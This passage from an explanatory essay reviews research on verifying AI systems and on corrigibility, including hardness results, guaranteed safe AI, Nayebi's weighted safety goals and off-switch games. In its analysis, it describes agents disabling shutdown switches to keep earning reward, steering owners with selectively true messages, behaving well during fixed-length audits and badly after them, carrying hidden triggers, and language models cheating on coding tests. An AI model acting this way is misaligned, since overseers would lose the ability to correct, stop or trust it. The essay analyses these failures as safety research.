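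It is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). One unit can check a requirement that at least one of three statements is true by calculating 1 − max(0, 1 − their sum). The results add up to the number of requirements only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A problem that is in NP and NP-hard is called NP-complete.

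The printed proof contains a small error. A network's inputs can be fractions, so the proof has to exclude values between 0 and 1, but its test also accepts 0.5. The result still holds, because two more units per input can calculate the distance between that input and 0.5. Requiring this distance to be 0.5 leaves only 0 and 1.

The owner hopes for the opposite, that no bad order exists. One bad order refutes a claim of safety, but no known kind of short proof works for every safe network. The class coNP consists of problems where a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Verifying that these networks are safe is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class.

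A computer that tries every on-off pattern will still get the right answer eventually, but if a problem is undecidable, no program gets every instance right, however long it runs. By Rice's theorem, every question about what a program computes is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. So no method can tell, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. We can still prove that a particular program does, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs.

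### Transformers that count

Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws on information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analysed a simplified type in which each attention step picks out a single position instead of mixing several. They asked whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, of any length. If accepting a text means approving a forbidden payment, the owner wants a proof that no such text exists.

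This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so solving it can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Unlike the NP results, this result rules out a polynomial-time method even if P = NP.

The reason is that a small transformer can accept only texts that contain a very long count. For example, it might require a text to list the binary numbers 0000, 0001 and so on up to 1111. At the end of each number, it looks back to the end of the previous one and checks that the new number is one higher. If the numbers have n digits, the shortest accepted text contains 2^n of them, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. By combining many such lists, Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed transformers whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which for n = 10 is a number with 309 digits.

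No model in use can read a text that long. If we limit the length to what fits in a model's context window, one run of the model can confirm that a text is bad, so proving that no bad text exists is a problem in coNP again. That is still hard, and even with a window of 100 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible texts has 470 digits.

Bergsträßer and colleagues note that tools for simpler networks have improved greatly over the past decade, while transformers "remain largely out of reach". They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode such large counters. They also prove a smaller upper bound for one restricted type, in which each layer attends only backwards and always picks the earliest match.

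### Claims that no certificate is possible

Agarwal uses results of this kind to argue that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable verifier finishes in polynomial time. The argument covers every non-trivial alignment property, meaning one that some systems have and others lack.

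Agarwal acknowledges that the argument from undecidability doesn't apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and numerical precision are finite. For these models, Agarwal relies on the result of Katz and colleagues, which shows that some properties are hard to verify but not that all are. Whether a network gives no discount on a €100 order is also a non-trivial property, but a single run is enough to check it.

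Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it can't distinguish an aligned system from one that misbehaves only on inputs the verifier didn't try. In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values.

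But a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even one that can't read θ could tell these two systems apart with one test at 0.05. In calculating how many aligned systems a verifier must reject, Agarwal places the limit after the verifier has chosen its tests. The argument may apply to an owner who rents her agent online and can see only its answers, but a developer can read the weights, and the method of Katz and colleagues uses them.

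Agarwal also tested a verifier that is sound and fast but not complete. Interval bound propagation takes a range of inputs and calculates the range of each unit's output, ignoring how the units are related. In the discount network, for orders of up to €1,000, the first unit's output is between 0 and 8 and the second's is between 0 and 5, so the method shows only that the discount is between −5% and 8%. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the discount stays below 4%. If we divide the orders above €500 into steps of €100, the method gives a discount between 2% and 4% in each step, which is enough for the proof.

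On a trained network with two inputs and 32 units, the method certified regions covering up to 49% of the area where the condition was supposed to hold, and failed on regions covering 64% or more. The experiment didn't divide the regions into smaller pieces, so these figures reflect the limits of this method more than the limits of fast verifiers in general. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have met the condition everywhere.

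Of the three properties, completeness seems the easiest for an owner to give up. A verifier that rejects many safe agents is still useful to her as long as it accepts one she can use. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which property it gives up and which inputs it covers.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes much further and claims that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao's proof that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete is standard and seems correct. The proof also covers systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the tolerated failure rate is below 2^−m for a system with m yes-or-no inputs. Yao applies the result to a tolerance of one in a billion, which the proof does not cover when m is 30 or more.

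At that tolerance, random testing is feasible however many inputs there are. Three billion tests without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence, and would take 35 days at a thousand tests a second. This assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the system will receive, and a fraudster would try to give it inputs that don't resemble them.

Several of Yao's more dramatic claims rest on proofs that fail. Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, so training would practically never find them. The argument is that every safe network has an unsafe one arbitrarily close to it. But Yao also assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the weights, so a network with some margin to spare stays safe under small enough changes, and such networks take up a positive volume. In extending the claim to systems with a tolerated failure rate, Yao treats a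 higher tolerance as if it made fewer systems acceptable. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen systems had a hazard probability below the 1% limit, which could hardly happen if acceptable systems had zero volume.

Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. A counterexample is a technique that replaces every system with one that always refuses. Another proof is about a system with a hidden trigger. Its conclusion is that finding the danger is as hard as breaking a code, but the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would reveal it 99.9% of the time.

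Monitoring a system while it runs also has limits. Großmann cites a proof that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require, for example, that money only goes to bank accounts someone has confirmed by phone. A world model describes the agent's surroundings, such as which programs can start a transfer and what the bank does with an order. A verifier then proves that the agent meets the specification in that world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. If no proof is available, the programme allows an estimate of this limit that becomes reliable as computing time increases.

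Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but an AI agent may also face fraudsters who deliberately search for its mistakes, a threat that ordinary traffic doesn't pose to a bridge.

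The hardness results are about verifying an arbitrary system, but a developer can change the system until the proof is easy. The firm could route all payments through a program that refuses any transfer above €500 without a signature. Such a program needs only a few lines of code, so a person can prove that it works. The proof holds whatever the agent's neural network does, so nobody has to analyse its billions of weights. As long as the tools cannot verify transformers, guarantees for an agent based on a language model will probably have to come from parts like this one. Agarwal considers exact verification practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers.

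The program will also block some urgent payments that the owner would have approved. It protects her money only if the agent has no other way to reach the account and can't forge a signature. These assumptions about the world belong in the world model, because a proof about the program can't establish them. The specification can also be wrong. An agent that splits a €5,000 invoice into ten payments of €500 follows the rule, but the owner probably wanted to prevent that too.

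Developers can also require a proof with each output. The firm can have the agent prove that each payment schedule works whichever customers pay late, and run a small program to check the proof. Each proof covers only one schedule, whereas proving that the agent always finds a working schedule would mean analysing the whole agent. If the agent can't find a proof, it asks the owner. The hardness results suggest that some good schedules have no short proof, so the owner would sometimes have to decide on schedules that were fine.

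*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) develops 22 types of certificate, with computer-checked proofs, for software built around language models. One type concerns how much edits to a text change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. This certificate is valid whenever its premise holds, which in tests was true for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. It was therefore usually unavailable for the kind of query an attacker might send.

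The broader the specification, the more of the difficulty lies in building the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, to be cautious by allowing for more outcomes than can really occur. A model for the payment program might fit on a page. A model for the rule that the agent must never harm anyone would need formal definitions of harm and causation, which they admit are hard to give in general, and some account of how people will respond to the agent's actions. Too much caution would make the agent useless, because if the model allows for possible harm from every e-mail, the verifier can't approve any of them.

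### Neither solvable nor sufficient?

Großmann argues that alignment is not a complete solution because it is not well defined, can't be solved in general even where somebody defines it, and would not be enough to make AI safe for society even if it were solved.

The hardness results support the second part. Großmann cites Katz, Bergsträßer, Agarwal and their colleagues, but only the coNP-completeness result from Yao. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify, so they give no reason to doubt the payment program. His objection is to the general guarantee for open-ended use, which he argues must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

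Another argument for the second part doesn't depend on the difficulty of verification. Großmann imagines a model that is forbidden to attack software and has to build a secure chat application. It notices an unknown flaw in a widely used library and uses an odd workaround to avoid the affected function. The model has attacked nothing, but the workaround could reveal to an attacker where the flaw is. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover everything that others might infer from the model's work.

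Großmann's argument that alignment is not well defined starts from a point that supporters of verification can accept. If people call a system misaligned whenever its actions turn out badly, nobody could have shown beforehand that it was aligned. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer in the year 2000, as its developers would have wished, and is blamed decades later for what others did with it. The standard for alignment therefore has to be fixed in advance. But people disagree about what it should be, and their values change, partly because of the AI systems they use. This is a problem for an instruction to respect the owner's values, but much less so for a limit of €500.

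The third part is that alignment doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. Großmann cites experiments in which teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the studies he cites shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

The problem can arise even with perfect proofs. Suppose a firm has 100 agents and can prove that none of them spends more than €1,000 a month. Together they can still spend €100,000 a month. If every agent follows a rule about each payment, such as the signature requirement, then the whole group follows it too, but this isn't true of a limit on each agent's total. In this case, the firm can limit total spending from the account that all the agents share.

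Other harms have no such shared point of control. Großmann gives the example of public offices that rely on the effort it takes to write an application. If AI agents make applying almost effortless, thousands of firms could overwhelm an office even if every application is legitimate and every agent follows its rules. He wants developers and institutions to watch for such effects after deployment and adapt together. Dalrymple and colleagues also say technical solutions are not sufficient, though their reason is that everyone would have to adopt them. Even universal adoption would not help the overwhelmed office if each firm's specification covered only its own agents.

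## Guaranteeing a few safety goals instead of all human values

Under Nayebi's general bound, the more objectives people and an AI system have to agree on, the more they have to communicate. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), he therefore proposes guaranteeing a short list of goals that would be worth having in almost any system. Together, these goals are meant to make the system corrigible, or disposed to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers. The owner knows she wants to be able to stop the agent, even though she can't say what she wants done with every folder.

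### Why an agent might protect itself from shutdown

An agent that scores points for clearing the inbox stops scoring once somebody switches it off. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to keep the owner away from the switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed what a solution to this off-switch problem would need. In Nayebi's paraphrase, the agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and must not press it itself or get others to press it. Any agents it creates must obey shutdown commands too. Apart from this, the original agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

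*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proposes solving the problem by making the agent uncertain about what the human wants. The agent can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the human wants an invoice paid. A correct payment is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and shutdown 0. Paying at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks every wrong payment.

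This incentive depends on the owner's judgment and on the agent's doubts. If she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, waiting is still worth 4. But if the agent is 95% sure that she wants the invoice paid, then with the same error rate, paying at once is worth 9 and waiting only 7.5, so the agent bypasses the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the opposite risk, where a very uncertain agent asks so often that it is of little use. The agent also has to know how reliable the owner is, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this brings back the problem of separating her goals from her errors.

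In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the agent each see only part of the situation, and giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait for her decision. Nayebi builds on this game, but he wants the agent to wait regardless of what she knows or how badly she decides.

### Five goals and their weights

Nayebi gives the agent five goals and adds up their weighted scores. The weights in this table are one choice that meets his conditions.

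| Goal | Score in one round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 1,000 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works is the same as if the agent had done nothing, down to −1 | 700 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 600 |
| Limited impact | 0 if a list of chosen features of the world is the same as if the agent had done nothing, down to −1 | 500 |
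| Task | −100 to 100 | 1 |

The features on the impact list might be whether somebody can still switch the agent off and whether its five goals are unchanged. With these two features, a definite change to one gives a score of −1/2. The impact goal discourages irreversible actions, which would remove options people had before.

Call the weights α₁ to α₅, the largest possible task score B, and the size of the smallest impact penalty c. Besides decreasing from α₁ to α₅, the weights must satisfy three conditions:

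- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

With B = 100 and c = 1/2, the right-hand sides are 950, 350 and 400, so the weights in the table pass.

Suppose the agent could earn the full 100 points for its task by paying an invoice immediately, but expects the owner to refuse if asked, which would give it −100 for the task. Paying immediately scores −1,000 + 100 = −900 on deference and task combined, while waiting for approval scores 1,000 − 100 = 900. Waiting still scores higher in the least favourable comparison. An agent that waits but also lies, has the greatest possible impact and does badly at its task scores −200, while one that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly scores −300.

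The cap on the task score is essential. If paying the invoice could earn 10,000 points at the same weight, the agent would pay it without asking. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi gave this as the reason a fixed penalty for resisting shutdown fails when the task reward has no limit.

Nayebi also claims to prove that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements, but his own five scores add up to a single reward. The proof applies to rewards that give nothing after shutdown, favour some catastrophes, and let the agent earn more future reward by tampering than it ever could honestly. An agent that maximises such a reward will resist shutdown. Nayebi replies that his weights make the sum behave like a ranking. That seems right, but it means that a single reward can work if it has the right parts in the right proportions, which ordinary RLHF does nothing to ensure.

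### What the single-round theorem guarantees

In a single round, an agent that maximises this sum always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements and keeps its impact to a minimum. It pursues its task within those limits. It waits no matter how irrational the owner is, because it gets the points for waiting whatever she answers.

The theorem assumes that the switch works. The rules of the game shut the agent down when the owner answers "off", so a firm would need a switch that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. The proof also assumes that waiting doesn't harm the switch, but an action the owner approves afterward can still damage it. For example, she might let the agent delete unused accounts, including the one she needs to shut it down.

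A truthful agent still has some room to steer her. In the last step of the proof, it chooses whichever true, low-impact message gives the highest expected task score, given how she tends to respond. An agent that scores points for clearing the inbox could tell her that the supplier has sent two reminders and leave out the changed bank details. Nayebi expects the impact goal to block true but misleading messages that lead to irreversible outcomes, but this only works if the list of features covers the payment.

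Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either. In Nayebi's example, every action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything. The agent meets all the single-round requirements, and the result is still −2. To prove that the agent does some good on average, Nayebi has to assume that shutdown is not harmful on average and that the overseer refuses every action that looks worse than shutdown. An owner who clicks "approve" on 300 e-mails a day probably won't refuse every such action.

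The theorem doesn't account for the owner's time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets an agent learn when to ask and when to act alone. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), asking reduces the payoff, so the best agent never asks about a proposal it knows to be good. Both approaches could save the owner a lot of work, but neither guarantees that the agent always waits.

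Nayebi calls his framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. An earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), uses a different model and claims to construct agents that satisfy all five requirements. It also describes an agent that provably meets all five but is still less corrigible than its designers would like.

### When the agent has to learn the goals

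The next theorem allows for errors. The agent may have learned slightly wrong scores, with a total that is off by at most ε_model, and its plan may fall short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs measure how comfortably the weights meet the three conditions. For the weights in the table they are 100, 500 and 50, so the second factor is 0.032. If the agent plans perfectly, a failure rate below 1% requires a total that is right to within 0.078 points, on a scale from −2,900 to 1,700.

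Nayebi's theorem requires the error to be small in every possible situation, although the abstract suggests that a small average error is enough. If the agent's learned measure of truthfulness accepts one false sentence in one situation, the agent's total score is off by 1,200 points there, and the bound on the probability of failure is 154. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, and other weights would not help, because the bound for this kind of mistake is always above 4. The list of goals is short, but truthfulness covers everything the agent might say. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that has learned the goals well only in what Nayebi calls safety-critical slices.

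### Many rounds

For an agent that works over many rounds, Nayebi adds up the scores of all the rounds, with each round counting γ times as much as the one before. He defines the action of creating a new agent so that the new agent inherits the same five goals. That definition doesn't cover an agent that delegates work to a model from another company.

An agent that cares much about later rounds could disable the switch to keep earning points for deference. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the owner is about to shut the agent down. If the agent disables the switch, it loses at most 3,200 points on deference, switch access and impact in this round. But if it survives, it can earn 1,000 points for waiting in every later round, for a discounted total of about 9,000 points if there are many later rounds.

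The theorem rules this out by requiring that later rounds count for little. In the extended version of the paper, Nayebi puts the limit on γ at 1/3 in the most favourable case. But raising one weight to meet its condition means raising the weights above it too, and γ must be below 1/11 for all the conditions to hold together, so the next round counts for at most 9% of the current one. For larger γ, he suggests capping the rewards. A cap that applies to every round also reduces what the agent gains by behaving well now, so with this proof it can't help once γ reaches 1/2.

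Nayebi answered a similar concern in an online discussion by saying that each safety goal tests the current step, so predictions about the future don't affect it. That would be true of an agent that first picked the safest actions for the current round and then used only the task score to plan ahead. But the agent in his theorem also adds up the safety scores over time. The reader who had raised the concern accepted that the first kind of agent would work, but thought it would be hard to train a real system to consider safety only in the current round.

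The probability of failure still grows only in proportion to the error, but it is also multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. At γ = 1/11, this factor is about 2.6 billion for ten rounds. Late rounds add so little to the total that an agent can behave badly in them and still have a nearly optimal total.

Two other parts of the theorem guarantee very little. The first concerns a meter that runs from 0, where humans have full control, to 1, where they have none. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that the meter ever passes a given level, provided the agent has committed no failure. For the halfway mark over 100 rounds, that limit is 99.9%. The second guarantees that the agent does more good than harm over many rounds, but it requires every safe round to be worth the maximum task score, and even then it allows no error.

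### Audits over a fixed number of steps

The theorems no longer apply if an attacker replaces the agent's goals. Nayebi shows that it is then undecidable whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. An agent might disable its off switch when a certain program finishes, and no method can tell for every program whether it will finish. But an overseer can check the next 1,000 steps by simulating them.

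Nayebi's audit estimates how often an agent violates corrigibility by running it many times in a simulated environment for a fixed number of steps, which takes polynomial time. He defines a safe agent as one that never violates corrigibility within those steps, but his test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below a quarter. An agent that disables its off switch in one run out of ten would pass. An efficient test for a rate of exactly zero could also be used to solve coNP-complete problems efficiently, which few researchers think is possible.

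An auditor can instead tolerate a rate of one in a thousand, which takes only about 3,000 clean runs to check. But Nayebi adds random noise to each result to protect users' privacy. At his weakest privacy setting, reducing the typical error from this noise to 0.0005 would take about eight million runs. He says the audit can keep the model's weights secret, but in his proof the verifier runs the simulation itself, so it needs the agent's code or somebody it trusts to run that code.

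An agent that disables its switch at step 5,000 will pass a 1,000-step audit that starts at step 1. Nayebi therefore recommends repeating the audit. If the firm regularly simulates the next 1,000 steps from the agent's current state, it may catch the change before it happens. This requires that the simulation resemble the office closely enough for the agent to behave the same way in both, and that nobody alter the agent between audits.

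### Will the agent ever get to its task?

Under a strict ranking, no gain on a lower goal can make up for any loss on a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for ranking a shutdown instruction above the task in this way. The task then needs no cap. But an agent that is never certain about anything might spend all its time on the top goal. If one more test of the switch raised the chance that it works from 99.99% to 99.991%, the agent would run that test before handling any invoice.

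Nayebi replies that the agent can easily reach the maximum score on his safety goals. It gets the maximum for deference by waiting, and the maximum for access by leaving the switch alone. It gains nothing by making the switch more reliable, so it is free to turn to its task. It would even lose points for improving the switch, including by repairing a broken one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Soares and colleagues originally wanted corrigible agents to repair such safety measures.

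Uncertainty about impact is harder to deal with. Suppose a useful action has a 1% chance of breaking the switch. With the weights in the table, this risk lowers the agent's expected score by 7 points for switch access and 2.5 for impact, so it would propose the action for a task reward of 10. Nayebi suggests rounding small impacts up, so that the agent loses 250 points even for this one. The agent then never takes such a risk for its task, but it may never propose anything, since almost every action has some small chance of breaking something. His other suggestion is to ignore impacts below a threshold, but then small risks can add up. After 100 actions that each had a 0.9% chance of breaking the switch, there would be only about a 40% chance that it still worked.

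### Getting the goals into a trained model

Nayebi's theorems show what an agent with these goals would do, but not how to train one. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly objects that if a highly capable system could overcome its limits but accepts them because it values doing so, somebody must already have aligned it with that value.

In the earlier version of his paper, Nayebi suggested ways to measure each goal in current language models. For example, developers could check statements against retrieved documents and use an ordinary RLHF reward for the task. In the published version, he describes the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not a "turn-key solution" for current models.

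Deference may be the easiest goal to secure, because the firm doesn't have to train it into the model. The firm can run the agent behind a program that blocks any action the owner hasn't approved, like the payment program that refuses large transfers without a signature. Truthfulness and impact are harder to enforce from outside the model because they require judgments about the world.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers some evidence from a different construction, which turns a given goal into one that accepts updates. In one small grid world, agents trained with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents that earned a bonus for accepting updates almost never behaved as intended. In another test, three language models had to write code that passed a series of tests. They cheated about 90% of the time and were almost always caught. When the prompt gave them the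 transformed goal, they no longer tried to avoid being shut down for cheating. This shows that the models can follow such a goal when a prompt states it, but not that they would have it after training. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes turning any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which could help check this in more realistic work.

### Who gives the orders, and what about deaths?

Nayebi's deference goal includes no check on who is answering. An agent that defers to whoever has the owner's password also defers to a thief who has stolen it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate overseers, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes combining corrigibility with ethical limits on misuse as an unsolved problem.

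It also gives the agent −1 for switching itself off, even if the agent has found that someone tampered with it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* doesn't assume that an agent is wrong to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) goes further and discusses making shutdown the agent's main goal. Such an agent would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it might cause trouble to get itself switched off.

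In the online discussion, another reader wanted "don't kill all the humans" in the core, because nobody could correct an agent if everyone were dead. Nayebi answered that it could go on the list of features under limited impact. When the reader asked why it should rank so low, Nayebi said designers could put it under switch access instead, but that the impact goal already outweighs the task.

That is only true if the designers adjust the weights. The impact score is an average, so with three features on the list, a change to one of them lowers the agent's total score by 500/3, or about 167 points. The task score can vary by up to 200 points, so an agent could accept deaths for a good enough result. To prevent this, the designers would have to raise the weight for impact above 600 and increase the larger weights too.

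Even then, the goal only compares the agent's action with doing nothing. If a fire breaks out and the owner doesn't answer, the agent loses no impact points by letting people die, but would lose 2,000 deference points by acting without her approval. Designers could allow exceptions for emergencies, but the agent would then have to judge what counts as an emergency and could no longer rely on the simple rule that makes deference easy to guarantee.

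## From worst-case theorems to systems in use

The agent the owner can buy is a trained language model, and nobody has proved much about it. Nayebi thinks his theorems are still relevant, arguing that if alignment is hard for his ideal agents, practical settings "can only be harder". Later in the paper, he writes more cautiously that weaker reasoning, noise and adversaries "can exacerbate the difficulty".

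### Weaker agents, easier tasks

On any single task, the stronger version is nearly right. Ideal agents could imitate whatever real agents do, so they never need more bits to reach the same standard. But real agents can need far fewer bits on an easy task than ideal agents need on a hard one. Suppose a very hard task takes ideal agents a billion bits and real agents ten billion, while sorting the firm's invoices takes ideal agents 60 bits and real agents 6,000. Real agents need more bits on both tasks, but they can still sort the invoices using less than a page of text. A worst-case lower bound applies only to the first task.

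Real agents can also settle for a lower standard, or do something the model leaves out, such as calling the supplier.

Nayebi's upper bounds support the argument even less, because a particular task may need far fewer messages than they allow. In the earlier version of his paper, Nayebi notes that his main bound assumes only one refinement of one participant's knowledge at a time, and that some exchanges may be much faster. Separating 2^30 states takes about a billion messages if each message splits a single group of states in two, but only 30 if each message halves the set of states still possible.

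### Hard puzzles that computers solve every day

Boolean satisfiability (SAT), a problem engineers have long worked with, is hard in the worst case but often easy in practice. The task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that they meet every requirement on a list, such as "the supplier is old or a contract is on file". SAT is NP-complete, and a problem with a million variables has 2^1,000,000 possible answers. Yet chip designers routinely give problems of this size to programs called SAT solvers and often have an answer within hours. A solver guesses some values, follows the consequences and, at each dead end, adds a requirement that prevents the same mistake elsewhere in the search. In problems that come from real designs, a modest number of these added requirements can rule out most of the possibilities.

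The same solvers can fail on a puzzle with 420 variables. The puzzle is to decide whether 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes if no two may share a hole. Counting shows that they don't, but a standard solver combines requirements two at a time instead of counting. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that proofs built this way grow exponentially with the number of holes. The size of a task is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, which also depends on whether the method can use the pattern in the task.

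Failures are harder to detect in oversight than in chip design. Anyone can check a solver's answer, and the engineer knows when the solver has run out of time. But an agent that misjudges the contract folder may delete it and report success.

A solver's rare failures also do little harm, whereas a single failure by an agent can outweigh thousands of successes. Suppose an agent handles 9,999 of 10,000 jobs correctly and saves its owner five minutes each time, which is worth about €33,000 at €40 an hour. If it deletes the only copy of a €100,000 contract on the remaining job, she would have been better off without it.

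Nobody designs a chip to make the solver fail, but the worst case matters when someone can choose an instance because it is hard. For example, no known solver can solve the factoring problem behind RSA encryption when it is written as a SAT puzzle. A fraudster writing an invoice can also look for a hard case. Worst-case theorems therefore matter most for work that strangers can influence, such as handling incoming mail, and less for tidying folders that only the firm's own staff fill.

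### Structure that makes sampling easy

Aaronson's procedure was hard for agents with limited computing power because they couldn't directly draw states that fit what they had heard. When the features are independent and yes-or-no, they can do this by tossing a weighted coin for each unknown feature. If the agent knows four of an invoice's 30 features, about 185 draws are enough to estimate an expected score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That takes fewer than 5,000 coin tosses, even though 2^26, or about 67 million, invoices are still possible.

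Real invoices don't have this structure. Changed bank details matter to the owner because they tend to go with fraud. If fraud were independent of every other feature, she couldn't tell from an invoice whether it was genuine.

A slightly richer model allows for this by assuming that the 30 features are independent once we know whether the invoice is fraudulent. It needs only 61 numbers: the share of invoices that are fraudulent, and the rate of each feature among genuine and among fraudulent invoices. A table of all combinations would need about two billion. For the owner, changed bank details raise the chance that a new supplier's invoice is fraudulent from 10% to 74%. If the amount is higher than last month's for 20% of genuine invoices and 60% of fraudulent ones, she should expect a higher amount 24% of the time before she looks at the bank details, and 49% of the time after she sees that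 they changed.

To sample a complete invoice that fits what she knows, she calculates the probability of fraud by Bayes' rule, tosses one coin for fraud, and then tosses one for each feature she hasn't seen. This still takes only a step or two per feature.

Treewidth measures how far a task is from being this simple. To find it, we first draw a line between any two features that depend on each other directly. In the fraud model, the only lines run from fraud to each of the other features. We then put the features into overlapping groups so that every line lies inside some group, and arrange the groups in a tree so that those containing any one feature form a connected part of it. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes that group smallest. The fraud model only needs pairs, each containing fraud and one other feature, so its treewidth is 1.

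A computer can work through such a tree group by group, using a table only for the combinations within each group. With n features and treewidth w, this takes on the order of n × 2^(w+1) steps. For 60 features, that is 240 steps if w is 1 and 3,840 if w is 5. If every feature depends directly on every other, w is 59 and the calculation takes about 69 billion billion steps. A graph with few lines can still have a large treewidth. If 900 features form a square grid and each depends only on its neighbours, the treewidth is 30 and the calculation takes about two trillion steps.

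Messages between the agents can destroy this structure. Suppose the features are independent coin tosses, and the owner says only that she would pay the invoice. If her rule for paying is a complicated formula in all 30 features, the agent has to find invoices that satisfy the formula, which is SAT again. If she instead says that the supplier is new, the agent can fix one more feature, and its task gets easier. RLHF mostly collects people's verdicts, but this is a reason for them to give an AI system their observations too.

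A short description of the task doesn't guarantee easy sampling either. "Multiply two random 300-digit primes" is a short description, and a computer can generate examples quickly. But sampling primes that have a given product requires factoring that product, and nobody knows a quick way to do that. Similarly, a language model can easily continue a text from its beginning, but sampling from texts that end in a given sentence can be much harder.

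Nayebi suggests that easy sampling and a common prior might make agreement tractable, but leaves open which real problems allow it. Without a common prior, easy sampling may not be enough. For example, the owner and agent remain stuck at 26% and 80%.

### Testing for structure

A firm can't establish by testing alone that its mail has a simple structure. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features look like fair coin tosses, but the number of yeses is always even. Any 29 features determine the last one, but those 29 are independent of each other, so checking all 435 pairs or 4,060 triples would not reveal the dependence. Even testing whether all D combinations of features are equally likely takes on the order of √D examples, which is about 33,000 for 30 features and a billion for 60.

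The firm can more easily test whether a simple model is good enough for a particular purpose. It could fit the fraud model to last year's mail, hide some features of this year's invoices, and see whether the model predicts them with the right frequencies. If it does, the firm has evidence that the model works on ordinary mail, but hardly any that it works on an invoice from someone who has studied the model and knows what it leaves out.

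Imposing a structure, as the payment program does, is often safer than looking for one. If such a program considers only four yes-or-no features, a reviewer has 16 cases to check, however complicated the rest of the invoice is.

### Caution that adjusts to failures

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a method that limits how often an agent causes harm in the long run, without requiring knowledge of the task's structure. The method makes no assumption about which situations arise or how likely they are, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses them.

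At each step the agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is always a safe default, such as leaving an invoice for the owner. Several weaker models, the overseers, then score every action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the default. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times penalty, where λ is the current level of caution. If paying the invoice has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 1, and leaving it for the owner has a usefulness of 0.3, the system pays as long as λ is below 0.6.

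After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α). The loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and a target of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action, so λ has no net change when harm occurs at the target rate of one action in 20.

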